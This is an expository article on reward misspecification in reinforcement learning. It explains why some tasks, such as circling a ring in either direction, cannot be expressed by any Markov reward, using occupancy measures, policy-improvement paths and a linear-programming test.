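# Inexpressible tasks as a source of reward misspecification

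## Tasks, Markov rewards and what counts as misspecification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number, and the designer uses it to specify the agent's task, for example by giving points for winning a game or a penalty for hitting a wall. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wanted. It can result from a mistake, such as forgetting to penalise broken crockery. It can also occur however careful the designer is, because some tasks don't fit any reward of the standard kind. Understanding this second case requires distinguishing the task from the reward and knowing how a reward determines a ranking of behaviours.

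### States, policies and value

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes it and many related models. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy picks at random, with fixed probabilities for each state.

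A robot moves on a ring of eight cells around a pillar. The state is only the number of the robot's cell, 0 to 7. The robot can step clockwise or counterclockwise, and every step succeeds. The designer wants it to keep circling the pillar, in either direction. The task comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's short account of a research paper with the same title. In that account, the robot moves in a small grid with an obstacle in the middle.

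A deterministic policy on this ring assigns a direction to each of the eight cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. Only two do what the designer wants, which are clockwise from every cell and counterclockwise from every cell. The other 254 mix the two directions. Under any of these, the robot leaves cell 0 and keeps going the same way until it reaches a cell where the policy reverses it, then moves back and forth between that cell and the previous one forever.

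The agent receives a reward after each step. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. On the ring, the current cell and the direction determine the next cell, so a Markov reward consists of sixteen numbers, one for each pair of cell and direction. When the next state is uncertain, one can average the reward over the possible next states and still write it as R(s, a), for state s and action a, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does. "One point per completed lap" is not a Markov reward on this ring, because the cell and direction do not determine whether the robot has just completed a lap.

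There are several reasons to accept the restriction to Markov rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in the paper that the ring task comes from, point out that economics, psychology and biology already use reward to mean the immediate worth of a state of affairs. They also point out that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Markov rewards are also the standard in the field. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add the computational reason that Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, the family of methods that finds a good plan by solving for one state at a time.

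The agent cares about the total over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less. That total is the return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Keeping it below 1 keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, as long as the rewards are bounded. It also makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step.

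Transitions and policies can be random, so the return can vary from run to run. The value of a policy is its average return from the start state, V(π) = E[G]. Every reward therefore ranks all policies by value.

There is a second way to compute value, and most of the theory of what rewards can express rests on it. Instead of following the robot through time, count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits exactly as one discounts later rewards:

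μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

This is the policy's occupancy measure. Skalse and colleagues call its entries visit counts. Others multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do, and then it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Value is then the reward for each pair times its occupancy, added up:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) · μ(s, a)

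A policy's value is the dot product of its occupancy, which the policy and the environment together determine, and the reward, which the designer chooses. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore get the same value under every Markov reward.

On the ring, for example, set γ = 0.9 and suppose the designer marks a finish line by giving a reward of 1 for a clockwise step out of cell 0 and 0 otherwise. The policy that circles clockwise takes that step at times 0, 8, 16 and so on, so its occupancy there, and therefore its value, is 1/(1 − 0.9⁸), or about 1.76. A policy that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 takes the same step at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, for an occupancy and value of 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26. The policy that circles counterclockwise never takes the step, so its value is 0.

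### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

The finish-line reward looks wrong when compared with what the designer wanted, which was circling. Abel and colleagues build this comparison into a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward he gets. She hopes that he will do her task as a result.

The thought experiment separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it to Bob. People in the field often conflate the two. Abel and colleagues propose treating reward as an answer only to the second. If the reward were the task itself, no reward could be wrong, and misspecification would be impossible by definition. Alice may also know much more than Bob can observe. She can see a robot circling the ring, while the state Bob receives is just a cell number.

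Abel and Ho describe the same division in terms borrowed from linguistics. A reward function is syntax, and its meaning is the preference over policies that it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward doubles each policy's value but changes no comparison between policies, so the original and doubled functions mean the same thing. The question then becomes one of expressive power, namely whether any Markov reward function expresses a given preference that Alice holds.

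Abel and colleagues argue that naming a best policy does not fully describe Alice's preference. Their example is a textbook grid world with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the task is to reach the goal quickly. Naming the best policy does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands at the start for ever, though Alice surely has a view on which is worse. They therefore define three richer kinds of task.

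The first is a set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the deterministic policies into good and bad. Circling the pillar is a task of this kind, with two good policies and 254 bad ones. A reward expresses the task if all the good policies have the same, optimal value from the start state and every bad policy has a strictly lower one. A looser version lets the good policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. Some tasks pass the looser test but fail the strict one.

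Alice might instead have a partial ordering of policies. She may think some policies are great, others good and a few disastrous, and she can leave any pair unranked if she has no opinion. The reward must reproduce every comparison she makes, including ties. Under the strict test, a set of acceptable policies is the special case with two levels.

She might instead care about individual runs rather than policies, and define the task as a partial ordering of trajectories. A trajectory records each state and action in a run of a fixed number of steps. The reward expresses the task if the trajectories' returns follow her ordering. This type of task suits instructions with fallbacks, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

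In each case Alice chooses only the reward. The environment's states, transitions and discount factor are fixed in advance. In practice, rewards are also used to guide the agent along the way so that it learns faster, but Abel and colleagues set this use aside.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that whether a reward can express a task depends heavily on the type of task. If a task is a single deterministic policy that should be optimal, Alice can always express it by giving a reward of 1 when Bob's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise, so the question of expressibility is close to trivial. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because training in any complicated environment stops well short of the optimum. Bob will end up with a suboptimal policy, so the reward should rank the suboptimal policies correctly too.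 That seems right, but a complete ordering requires Alice to rank many policies she has never considered. A partial ordering lets her leave those unranked. Under either definition, "inexpressible" has a definite meaning only once the task type is specified.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that Alice can always express her task as a reward. This belief is usually stated as the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, posted on a web page in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected running total of one number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among three dogmas that the field should relax. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence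 as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

Sutton's sentence is informal, and whether it is true depends on what "goals and purposes" covers. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, which are an agent's streams of observations and actions. They state such preferences without reference to a particular environment, then work out which conditions a preference must meet for a Markov reward to represent it. They object to defining goals through policies, as Abel and colleagues did in 2021, because a goal that already spells out the behaviour leaves the agent nothing to work out. The objection is fair for an account of intelligence, but it has less force for misspecification, where the question is whether translating Alice's comparisons into a reward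 preserves them, however she arrived at them.

### What counts as misspecification

Most definitions of misspecification start from a reward that the designer already has. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, there is a true reward function, and the designer must give the agent a proxy for it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a reward function over outcomes also represents what the designer wants, but it is too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's preference ordering.

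These definitions work well when a true reward exists in the same form as the proxy. They are hard to apply to a task that no Markov reward expresses, because there is then no true Markov reward to compare the proxy with. It is safer to define misspecification as disagreement with the intended task. A reward is misspecified when it gives some bad policy at least the value of a good one, or when it ranks two policies or two trajectories in an order that Alice rejects. If some Markov reward does express the task, that reward can serve as the true one, and the older definitions still apply.

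Some mismatches between a reward and what the designer wants are worse than others. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would much prefer. They call the robot's reward and the owner's reward a hackable pair, because one can rise while the other falls. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, its reward never ranks an outcome above one the owner prefers. But it gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen as well, so for an owner who cares about that difference it is still misspecified, though fairly harmlessly.

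A misspecified reward can also look reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers tend to choose proxies that track the real objective under ordinary behaviour. In their traffic simulation, the objective is a low total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Higher speed goes with less commuting time when the simulated cars drive roughly as people do. This correlation breaks down when an agent optimises speed so hard that the cars no longer drive that way.

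On the ring, the finish-line reward fails even the looser test for a set of acceptable policies, because shuttling between two cells gets about three times the value of circling clockwise, and circling counterclockwise gets nothing. But this reward is clumsy and uses only one of the sixteen numbers, all of which Alice can change.

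## Why some tasks have no Markov reward

Changing the other fifteen numbers does not help. No matter what rewards Alice assigns to the steps around the ring, at least one of the 254 bad policies does as well as one of the two good ones. The reason is easier to see in a smaller task, which Abel and colleagues use to prove their main theorem.

### A task with two states

Bob starts in a left state and switches between it and a right state at every step, whatever he does. In each state he can take action 1 or action 2, and Alice wants him to choose each action in exactly one state. The four deterministic policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is his action on the left and the second is his action on the right. Alice accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

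A Markov reward for this environment consists of four numbers: l₁ and l₂ for the two actions on the left, and r₁ and r₂ for the two on the right. Bob is on the left at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the reward he earns there has a total weight of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). He is on the right one step later each time, which gives that reward a total weight of γ/(1 − γ²). The four values are therefore:

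V₁₁ = (l₁ + γ r₁) / (1 − γ²)

V₁₂ = (l₁ + γ r₂) / (1 − γ²)

V₂₁ = (l₂ + γ r₁) / (1 − γ²)

V₂₂ = (l₂ + γ r₂) / (1 − γ²)

V₁₁ and V₂₂ together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do V₁₂ and V₂₁. Hence

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both rejected ones, the right-hand side would be larger than the left. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses the task. This holds even if 12 and 21 have different values, so the task fails the looser test as well as the strict one.

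A coin toss shows that the reward doesn't capture which actions go together. Suppose Bob tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between 12 and 21, or instead to choose between 11 and 22. Either way, he has an even chance of taking each action in each state. The two cases differ only in which actions go together, which is all Alice cares about. A Markov reward assigns a separate value to each state-action pair and adds up the values, so both coin tosses have the same expected value.

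The same example shows that the other two types of task can also be inexpressible. No Markov reward can express the partial ordering that puts 12 and 21 above 11 and 22. For trajectories, Alice can rank Bob's possible first two steps in the same way. Taking action 1 and then action 2 has a return of l₁ + γ r₂, and the other three returns follow the same pattern. The returns of 12 and 21 therefore have the same sum as those of 11 and 22, so 12 and 21 can't both rank above 11 and 22. Together, these cases prove Theorem 4.1 of Abel and colleagues, that for each of the three task types, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

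### Circling the ring

The ring needs a different argument because the robot's action now affects which cell it visits next. We start with the strict test and suppose that some reward makes both circling policies optimal from cell 0.

The clockwise policy passes through every cell. It must be optimal from each of them, since otherwise the robot could circle as far as the offending cell, switch to something better and beat the optimum. So clockwise is an optimal action in every cell. The same argument applied to the counterclockwise policy makes counterclockwise an optimal action in every cell too. Write V*(c) for the best value available from cell c, and count cells around the ring so that cell 8 is cell 0 again. Then

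V*(c) = R(c, clockwise) + γ V*(c + 1) = R(c, counterclockwise) + γ V*(c − 1)

Now let the robot follow any policy at all. Whichever way it steps, one of these two equations holds for that step. Chaining n of them together gives

V*(0) = (discounted rewards from the first n steps) + γⁿ V*(current cell)

The last term goes to zero as n grows, so the policy's value is V*(0). All 256 policies are therefore optimal, including the 254 that Alice rejects. For example, a reward of 1 for every step in either direction gives every policy a value of 10 when γ = 0.9.

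Abel and colleagues attribute the failure to the task's dependence on the past. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on whether the robot was already going clockwise, and the cell number doesn't record that.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Every Markov reward determines a set of optimal actions in each state, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from these sets. Alice can produce any combination of nonempty sets by giving a reward of 0 for the actions in them and −1 for the rest. But she can't make the choice in one state depend on the choice in another. To make circling in either direction optimal, she has to make both directions optimal in every cell, and then moving back and forth is also optimal. This result requires "optimal" to mean optimal from every state. If Alice judges policies only by their value from the start state, an optimal policy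 may do anything in states it never visits.

### Acceptable policies must be neighbours

The ring proof does not settle the looser test, which Alice would pass by giving the two circling policies different values, both higher than every other policy's. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result about Markov decision processes, shows that she cannot do this. It also explains much of what makes a task inexpressible.

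If a policy is suboptimal from some state, the theorem guarantees that there is a state where changing the policy's action raises the value from that state and lowers it from no other. This step can be repeated until the policy is optimal from every state. The process must end because there are finitely many policies and none can recur. The value from the start state never drops during this process.

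Suppose a reward passes the looser test and such a path starts at an acceptable policy. Each later policy has at least as high a value from the start state as the one before it. Since every bad policy has a strictly lower value than every acceptable one, the whole path stays inside the acceptable set. Paths from two acceptable policies may lead to different optimal policies, but we can turn one optimal policy into the other by changing the action in one state at a time, since every mixture of optimal actions is optimal.

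Therefore, if a task is expressible, one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one state's action at a time, without passing through a bad policy. Abel and colleagues use this property in the proof behind their reward-design algorithm, though they don't spell out the case of several optimal policies.

Circling on the ring fails the looser test too, because the two circling policies differ in all eight cells and every policy that goes clockwise in some cells and counterclockwise in others is bad. For example, suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and 0.9 for each counterclockwise step, with γ = 0.9. Clockwise circling then has a value of 10 and counterclockwise circling has a value of 9. But if the robot goes counterclockwise everywhere except in cell 0, it moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 and receives rewards of 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and so on.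 This bad policy has a value of about 9.53, which is higher than the value of counterclockwise circling.

Being connected in this way is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Bob moves through three states in a fixed cycle, with two actions in each, and Alice accepts 111, 112, 122 and 222. Each policy in this list differs from the next in one state. But V₁₁₁ + V₂₂₂ = V₁₂₁ + V₂₁₂, for the same reason as in the two-state task, so no reward can rank both 111 and 222 above 121 and 212, which are both bad.

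### The geometry of occupancy

The formula for value as the dot product of reward and occupancy gives a complete condition. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, Bob's discounted number of visits is about 5.26 on the left and 4.74 on the right. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes action 2 in the left and right states. The policy 11 is at (0, 0), 12 is at (0, 4.74), 21 is at (5.26, 0) and 22 is at (5.26, 4.74). These points are the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable policies at opposite corners. Value is a linear function of position, so a reward and a cut-off value define a straight line across the plot. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

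Miura (2023) turns this into a general test in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. One region contains the occupancies of the good policies and all their weighted averages, and a second region contains the same for the bad policies. A single Markov reward can give every good policy a higher value than every bad one exactly when the two regions don't overlap. In the two-state task, the regions are the two diagonals of the rectangle, and they cross in the middle, which is the geometric form of the equation V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

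Miura also shows that Alice can express the two-state task with a small addition if she isn't limited to maximising a single reward. Alice requires the discounted count of Bob's uses of action 2 to lie between 2 and 8. The acceptable policies have totals of 4.74 and 5.26, while the rejected ones have 0 and 10. To set this range, she uses one reward that is positive each time Bob takes action 2 and another that is negative, with a lower bound on the total of each. A single reward can only favour more or less of action 2 in each state.

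The same picture explains why single-action changes matter. The possible occupancies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that corners joined by an edge correspond to policies that differ in exactly one state. They prove this for long-run average cost, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. Their result carries over to discounted values because discounting is equivalent to returning the agent to the start with probability 1 − γ at each step. An improvement path therefore follows the polytope's edges, and the value never decreases along it.

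### Changing the transitions or the discount

Alice might hope to make the two-state task expressible by changing something other than the reward. The cancellation in the first proof depends on Bob switching states whichever action he takes. If action 1 kept him in place and action 2 moved him, the four values would be quite different.

It would not help, because in that environment both 11 and 12 keep Bob on the left forever, so they have the same value, although Alice accepts only 12. In Proposition 4.2, Abel and colleagues state more generally that some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice chooses either the transitions or the discount along with the reward. Their example is the two-state task. Their proof mostly asserts this, but the path argument shows why it is true. Policies 12 and 21 differ in two states, and the only policies one change away from either are 11 and 22, which are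 both bad. This argument holds for any transitions and any discount below 1, so Alice could change both at once and still fail.

The argument also applies to environments with more than two states. In any finite environment where at least two states offer a choice of action, Alice can pick two policies that differ in exactly two states and accept only those. No Markov reward expresses that task. Abel and colleagues suspected in 2021 that such examples exist whenever there are at least two states and two actions. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of Theorem 4.1, that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of policies, is slightly too strong. With only one state, a policy is just an action, and Alice can give a reward of 1 for the actions she accepts and 0 for the others.

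Proposition 4.2 keeps the set of states fixed. Giving Bob a memory changes that set, and is a different kind of repair.

### Policies that differ only where Bob never goes

Some tasks are inexpressible for the much less interesting reason that they distinguish between policies that differ only in states Bob never reaches. Suppose Bob starts in the left-hand state and stays there whatever he does. Alice accepts only the policy 21, which takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 on the right. The policy 22 also takes action 2 on the left, so the two have the same occupancy, and no reward can make 21 acceptable and 22 bad.

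In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues call this the steady state case. They call the task of choosing each action in exactly one state the entailment case, because making policies 12 and 21 optimal entails that 11 and 22 are optimal too.

Steady-state examples are common because any state that a policy never visits creates one. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) makes the same point for runs of fixed length, where policies that differ only in unreachable states have identical visit frequencies. On the ring, a robot shuttling between cells 0 and 1 never visits the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 policies describe the same behaviour. The 256 policies produce only 16 different behaviours from cell 0. Alice wants two of these, and each comes from a single policy, so the circling task doesn't rely on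 unreachable cells.

The steady-state case is weak evidence against the reward hypothesis. Someone watching Bob could never tell 21 from 22, so it is hard to see what goal or purpose Alice would serve by insisting on one of them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) excludes such preferences with an axiom that a rational agent is indifferent between two policies in a given state if they generate identical processes from that state. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that the agent would need to experience outcomes that cannot happen in order to achieve its goal. Miura sets aside any task in which a good policy and a bad one have the same occupancy.

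If Alice cares what Bob would do on the right because something might push him there, then she thinks he could end up there, and the transition function that rules this out is wrong. Once the model includes even a small chance of it, policies 21 and 22 have different occupancies and a reward can separate them. If she doesn't think it could happen, she loses nothing by accepting both policies.

Neither reply works for the entailment case. A robot that circles the pillar behaves visibly differently from one that shuttles between two cells, and Alice has an ordinary reason to prefer the first. Theorem 4.1 requires only one example for each task type, and the two-state task is an example in which every policy visits both states.

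### Exact and range realisation

The strict test, exact realisation, requires a reward under which all acceptable policies are equally good and better than every other policy. The looser test, range realisation, lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that some sets of acceptable policies pass the looser test but fail the strict one.

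Their example uses the two-state environment in which Bob always alternates. This time Alice accepts 11, 12 and 21, and rejects only 22. In other words, Bob must take action 1 at least once in each round trip. For exact realisation the three acceptable policies need the same value. But

V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ − V₁₁

so if the three values on the right are equal, V₂₂ equals them as well, and the bad policy ties with the good ones. Range realisation is easy. Alice pays 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. With γ = 0.9, the policy 11 then has a value of 10, 12 has about 5.26, 21 has about 4.74 and 22 has 0.

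The four policies form fifteen non-empty sets. Nine are exactly realisable, one for each way of choosing a menu in both states. The four sets with three policies are realisable only in the looser sense. No reward realises the remaining two sets, {12, 21} and its mirror image {11, 22}, in either sense.

Abel and colleagues treat exact realisation as the standard test because it fits their account of policy orderings. Which test matters for misspecification depends on what Alice means by "acceptable". If she means only that any of the three policies will do, the range reward is harmless, because Bob will learn 11 and she is content with that. If she means that the three are equally good, a reward that gives more than twice as much for 11 as for 21 misrepresents her view, and so will every other reward that keeps 22 below the others. General claims about inexpressible tasks therefore seem safer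 if they rest on examples that fail both tests, as circling the ring does.

### A program that decides the question

Working through the algebra by hand is practical only for tiny tasks. For larger ones, Abel and colleagues show that Alice can settle the question with a linear program, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works because value is linear in the reward. Once Alice has computed two policies' occupancies, requiring one policy to beat the other gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

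There are usually far too many bad policies for Alice to write down one such inequality for each. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, deterministic policies. The algorithm uses only the fringe, the bad policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. If Alice accepts a single policy in that environment, its fringe has 20 × 3 = 60 members.

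For exact realisation, the unknowns are the rewards and one extra number ε, the margin between good and bad. Write μ_g for the occupancy of one acceptable policy, chosen as a reference. The program is:

maximise ε

subject to R · μ_h = R · μ_g for every other acceptable policy h

and R · μ_f + ε ≤ R · μ_g for every fringe policy f

The margin is there because a reward of 0 everywhere satisfies all the constraints when ε = 0 but makes every policy equally good. If the largest possible ε is positive, the program returns the rewards that achieve it. If it is 0, the task is inexpressible. For range realisation, Alice drops the equalities and compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy.

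The program can safely ignore the bad policies beyond the fringe. If it finds a positive margin, every fringe policy has a lower value than every acceptable policy. Values never fall along an improvement path, so a path that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on the fringe. At least one optimal policy is therefore acceptable. Any bad policy has an improvement path to that optimal policy, since one can switch between optimal policies one state at a time. That path must cross the fringe before it enters the acceptable set, so the bad policy's value is no higher than some fringe policy's and is therefore lower than every acceptable policy's.

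On the original two-state task, the acceptable policies are 12 and 21 and the fringe is 11 and 22. The constraints are:

V₁₂ = V₂₁

V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂

V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂

Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. Since V₁₂ = V₂₁, the right-hand side equals V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. So ε cannot be positive, and the program correctly finds that no reward exists. If Alice accepts only 12, the fringe is the same but the equality constraint no longer applies. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the best margin is then about 9.47. The program has no constraint on 21, but the value of 21 is still well below that of 12.

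That limit on the rewards is necessary in practice, though the published pseudocode omits it. Without it, Alice could double every reward, which would double ε, so an expressible task would have no largest margin. Capping the rewards loses nothing, since scaling them down leaves every comparison unchanged. The published bound on the size of the fringe also needs to include the number of states. It multiplies only the number of acceptable policies by the number of actions, which would allow at most 4 fringe policies for the ring, when there are 16.

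Neither slip affects the main result. The number of constraints grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Abel and colleagues extend the method to the other task types. For a policy ordering, each of Alice's comparisons becomes one constraint. For a trajectory ordering, discounted counts of the state-action pairs in each trajectory replace the occupancies. In all three cases the program either finds a reward or shows that none exists, provided Alice may use any real numbers as rewards.

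However, the program's running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's description of the task. If she ranks every policy in the environment with 20 states, that description has about a trillion entries. She also needs to know the transition function, since the occupancies depend on it. So the program is more useful for analysing small environments than for designing rewards in large ones. Abel and colleagues ran it on randomly generated tasks in environments with a handful of states to estimate how often a reward exists.

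A negative answer means Alice should stop adjusting the reward, because no setting of the numbers will work. In their extended abstract, Abel and colleagues suggest that it may also mean the state leaves out something the task depends on, as the cell number on the ring leaves out the robot's direction.

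## Does an inexpressible task make every reward a proxy?

If no Markov reward expresses Alice's task, she still has to give Bob something to maximise. Whatever she gives him would seem to be a proxy, meaning a reward that Bob optimises in place of the task and that disagrees with the task somewhere. In steps, the argument is:

1. No Markov reward expresses Alice's task in Bob's environment.
2. Bob learns by maximising a single Markov reward.
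3. A reward that doesn't express the task disagrees with it somewhere.
4. Therefore, whichever reward Alice chooses, Bob maximises a proxy.

The argument is valid, and premise 3 is true by definition. Alice could avoid the conclusion by dropping premise 2 and using several Markov rewards, which Miura proves can together pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. If she uses only one reward, whether the argument is sound depends on premise 1, which is true for some kinds of task and false for others. Even if the conclusion holds, Bob may still behave well, because a proxy only has to disagree with the task somewhere.

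### When the task is a single policy

If Alice's task is one deterministic policy, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. She can reward Bob for copying the policy, for example with +1 for each matching action and −1 for any other. Bob then gets less reward if he departs from the policy in any state he reaches.

The policy does have to be deterministic. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that mixture is optimal, each move must be optimal on its own, so always playing rock is optimal too.

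The same trick works for a set of acceptable deterministic policies. Even if no reward expresses the whole set, Alice can pick any policy in it and reward Bob for copying that one. Bob's best policy is then acceptable.

However, Alice must know the right action in every state before she can write the reward. On the ring, that means eight entries. For a board game or a walking robot, she would need to have solved the problem already, and she could then give Bob the solution instead of having him learn it.

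An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows how much knowledge such a reward can contain. They used the grid world with the goal and the fire again, but the agent now slips sideways with probability 0.35. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, these policies choose a sideways action and rely on a slip to make progress. The researchers computed a reward from this pair and compared it with the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, quickly found an acceptable policy under the computed reward. Under the usual reward, it settled slightly short of an acceptable policy. The researchers expected the speed because the set of acceptable policies already specifies so much, including the sideways trick, which somebody had to work out before the reward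 could be computed.

Alice can usually reward Bob for reaching a goal without knowing how to reach it, which is much of the appeal of reinforcement learning. The single-policy reply to the proxy argument is correct, but it only helps a designer who doesn't need the agent to find the solution.

### When the task is a set or an ordering

If the task is a set of acceptable policies or an ordering, premise 1 can be true, and then every reward conflicts with Alice's judgment somewhere. The conflict can be mild, as when a reward assigns different values to policies she considers equally good. In the two-state environment, for example, she accepted 11, 12 and 21, but the reward gave 11 more than twice the value of 21.

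A reward may also give equal value to two policies when Alice prefers one of them. Suppose she wants a robot to avoid collisions above all else, and to save power only as a way of choosing between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses priorities like these, except in degenerate cases. Yet there is a sensible reward, one for avoiding collisions alone, that never ranks a policy above one that Alice prefers. It only ties equally safe policies that use different amounts of power.

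The serious kind of disagreement is a reversal, where the reward gives a higher value to the policy that Alice likes less. In the original two-state task, where she accepts only 12 and 21, every reward produces a reversal unless it gives all four policies the same value. Suppose that neither bad policy has a higher value than a good one. Then V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ and V₂₁ ≥ V₂₂. But V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, so both must be equalities. Pairing the policies the other way gives V₁₂ = V₂₂ and V₂₁ = V₁₁, so all four values are equal.

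A similar argument applies to the ring. If one of the circling policies isn't optimal, changing its action in some cell raises its value, because circling visits every cell. The changed policy is one of the bad ones, so the reward ranks a bad policy above a good one. If both circling policies are optimal, all 256 policies tie.

For orderings of trajectories, one might expect trouble only when Alice's preferences depend on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that the requirement is stricter. They study preferences over lotteries, which are random choices between trajectories. They assume the standard axioms of expected utility and add that Alice can ignore the past when she compares futures. Her preferences then have the form

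u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) · u(the rest)

where r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier. Ordinary discounting requires m to be the same for every step, and nothing in these axioms guarantees that.

For example, suppose that Bob's first step either preserves the worth of what follows or halves it, and leads to the same state either way. His second step is then worth 1 or 0. Alice compares two coin tosses. One gives "preserve, then 1" or "halve, then 0", and the other gives "preserve, then 0" or "halve, then 1". Both contain the same steps with the same probabilities, so a discounted sum of Markov rewards gives them the same value. Under Alice's preferences, the first toss is better by 0.25. Her choices between futures never depend on the past, but no Markov reward with an ordinary discount can represent her preferences.

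### What the disagreement costs on the ring

The simplest plausible reward for the ring pays 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for each counterclockwise step. With γ = 0.9 and a start in cell 0, it gives these values:

| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Circle clockwise | Yes | 10 |
| Clockwise in cells 0 to 6, counterclockwise in cell 7 | No | 7.48 |
| Shuttle between cells 0 and 1 | No | 5.26 |
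| Circle counterclockwise | Yes | 0 |

The best policy is acceptable, but the other acceptable policy ranks last of all 256 because every bad policy eventually takes a clockwise step.

If Bob finds the best policy and the ring stays as it is, this does Alice no harm, because she wanted circling in either direction and she gets it. Bob should have no trouble finding that policy on a ring of eight cells.

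The ranking matters if training stops early. Suppose Bob starts by circling counterclockwise and then switches one cell at a time to clockwise, beginning with cell 0. His value rises with every change:

0 → 5.26 → 5.74 → 6.16 → 6.55 → 6.89 → 7.20 → 7.48 → 10

The reward rises steadily during training, but the robot circles at the start, shuttles between two cells under all seven intermediate policies, and circles again only after the last change. If training stops one change early, Bob has gone from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one while earning three-quarters of the maximum reward.

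A reward can also fail if something blocks the rewarded route. Suppose a one-way gate between cells 3 and 4 lets the robot through only counterclockwise. The robot can still do Alice's task, but only in that direction. If the reward is for choosing "clockwise" whether or not the robot moves, Bob's best policy is to drive to cell 3 and push against the gate forever, for a value of 10. If the reward is only for completed clockwise steps, his best policy is to shuttle between cells 2 and 3, for a value of 6.16. Circling counterclockwise still has a value of 0. Even a perfect optimiser therefore fails at a task it could have done, and rewarding counterclockwise steps would have fixed this.

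Reusing a reward in a new environment carries the same risk. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them. They conclude that Alice needs to know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. If she can list the possible environments, an extension of their linear program searches for one reward that works in all of them.

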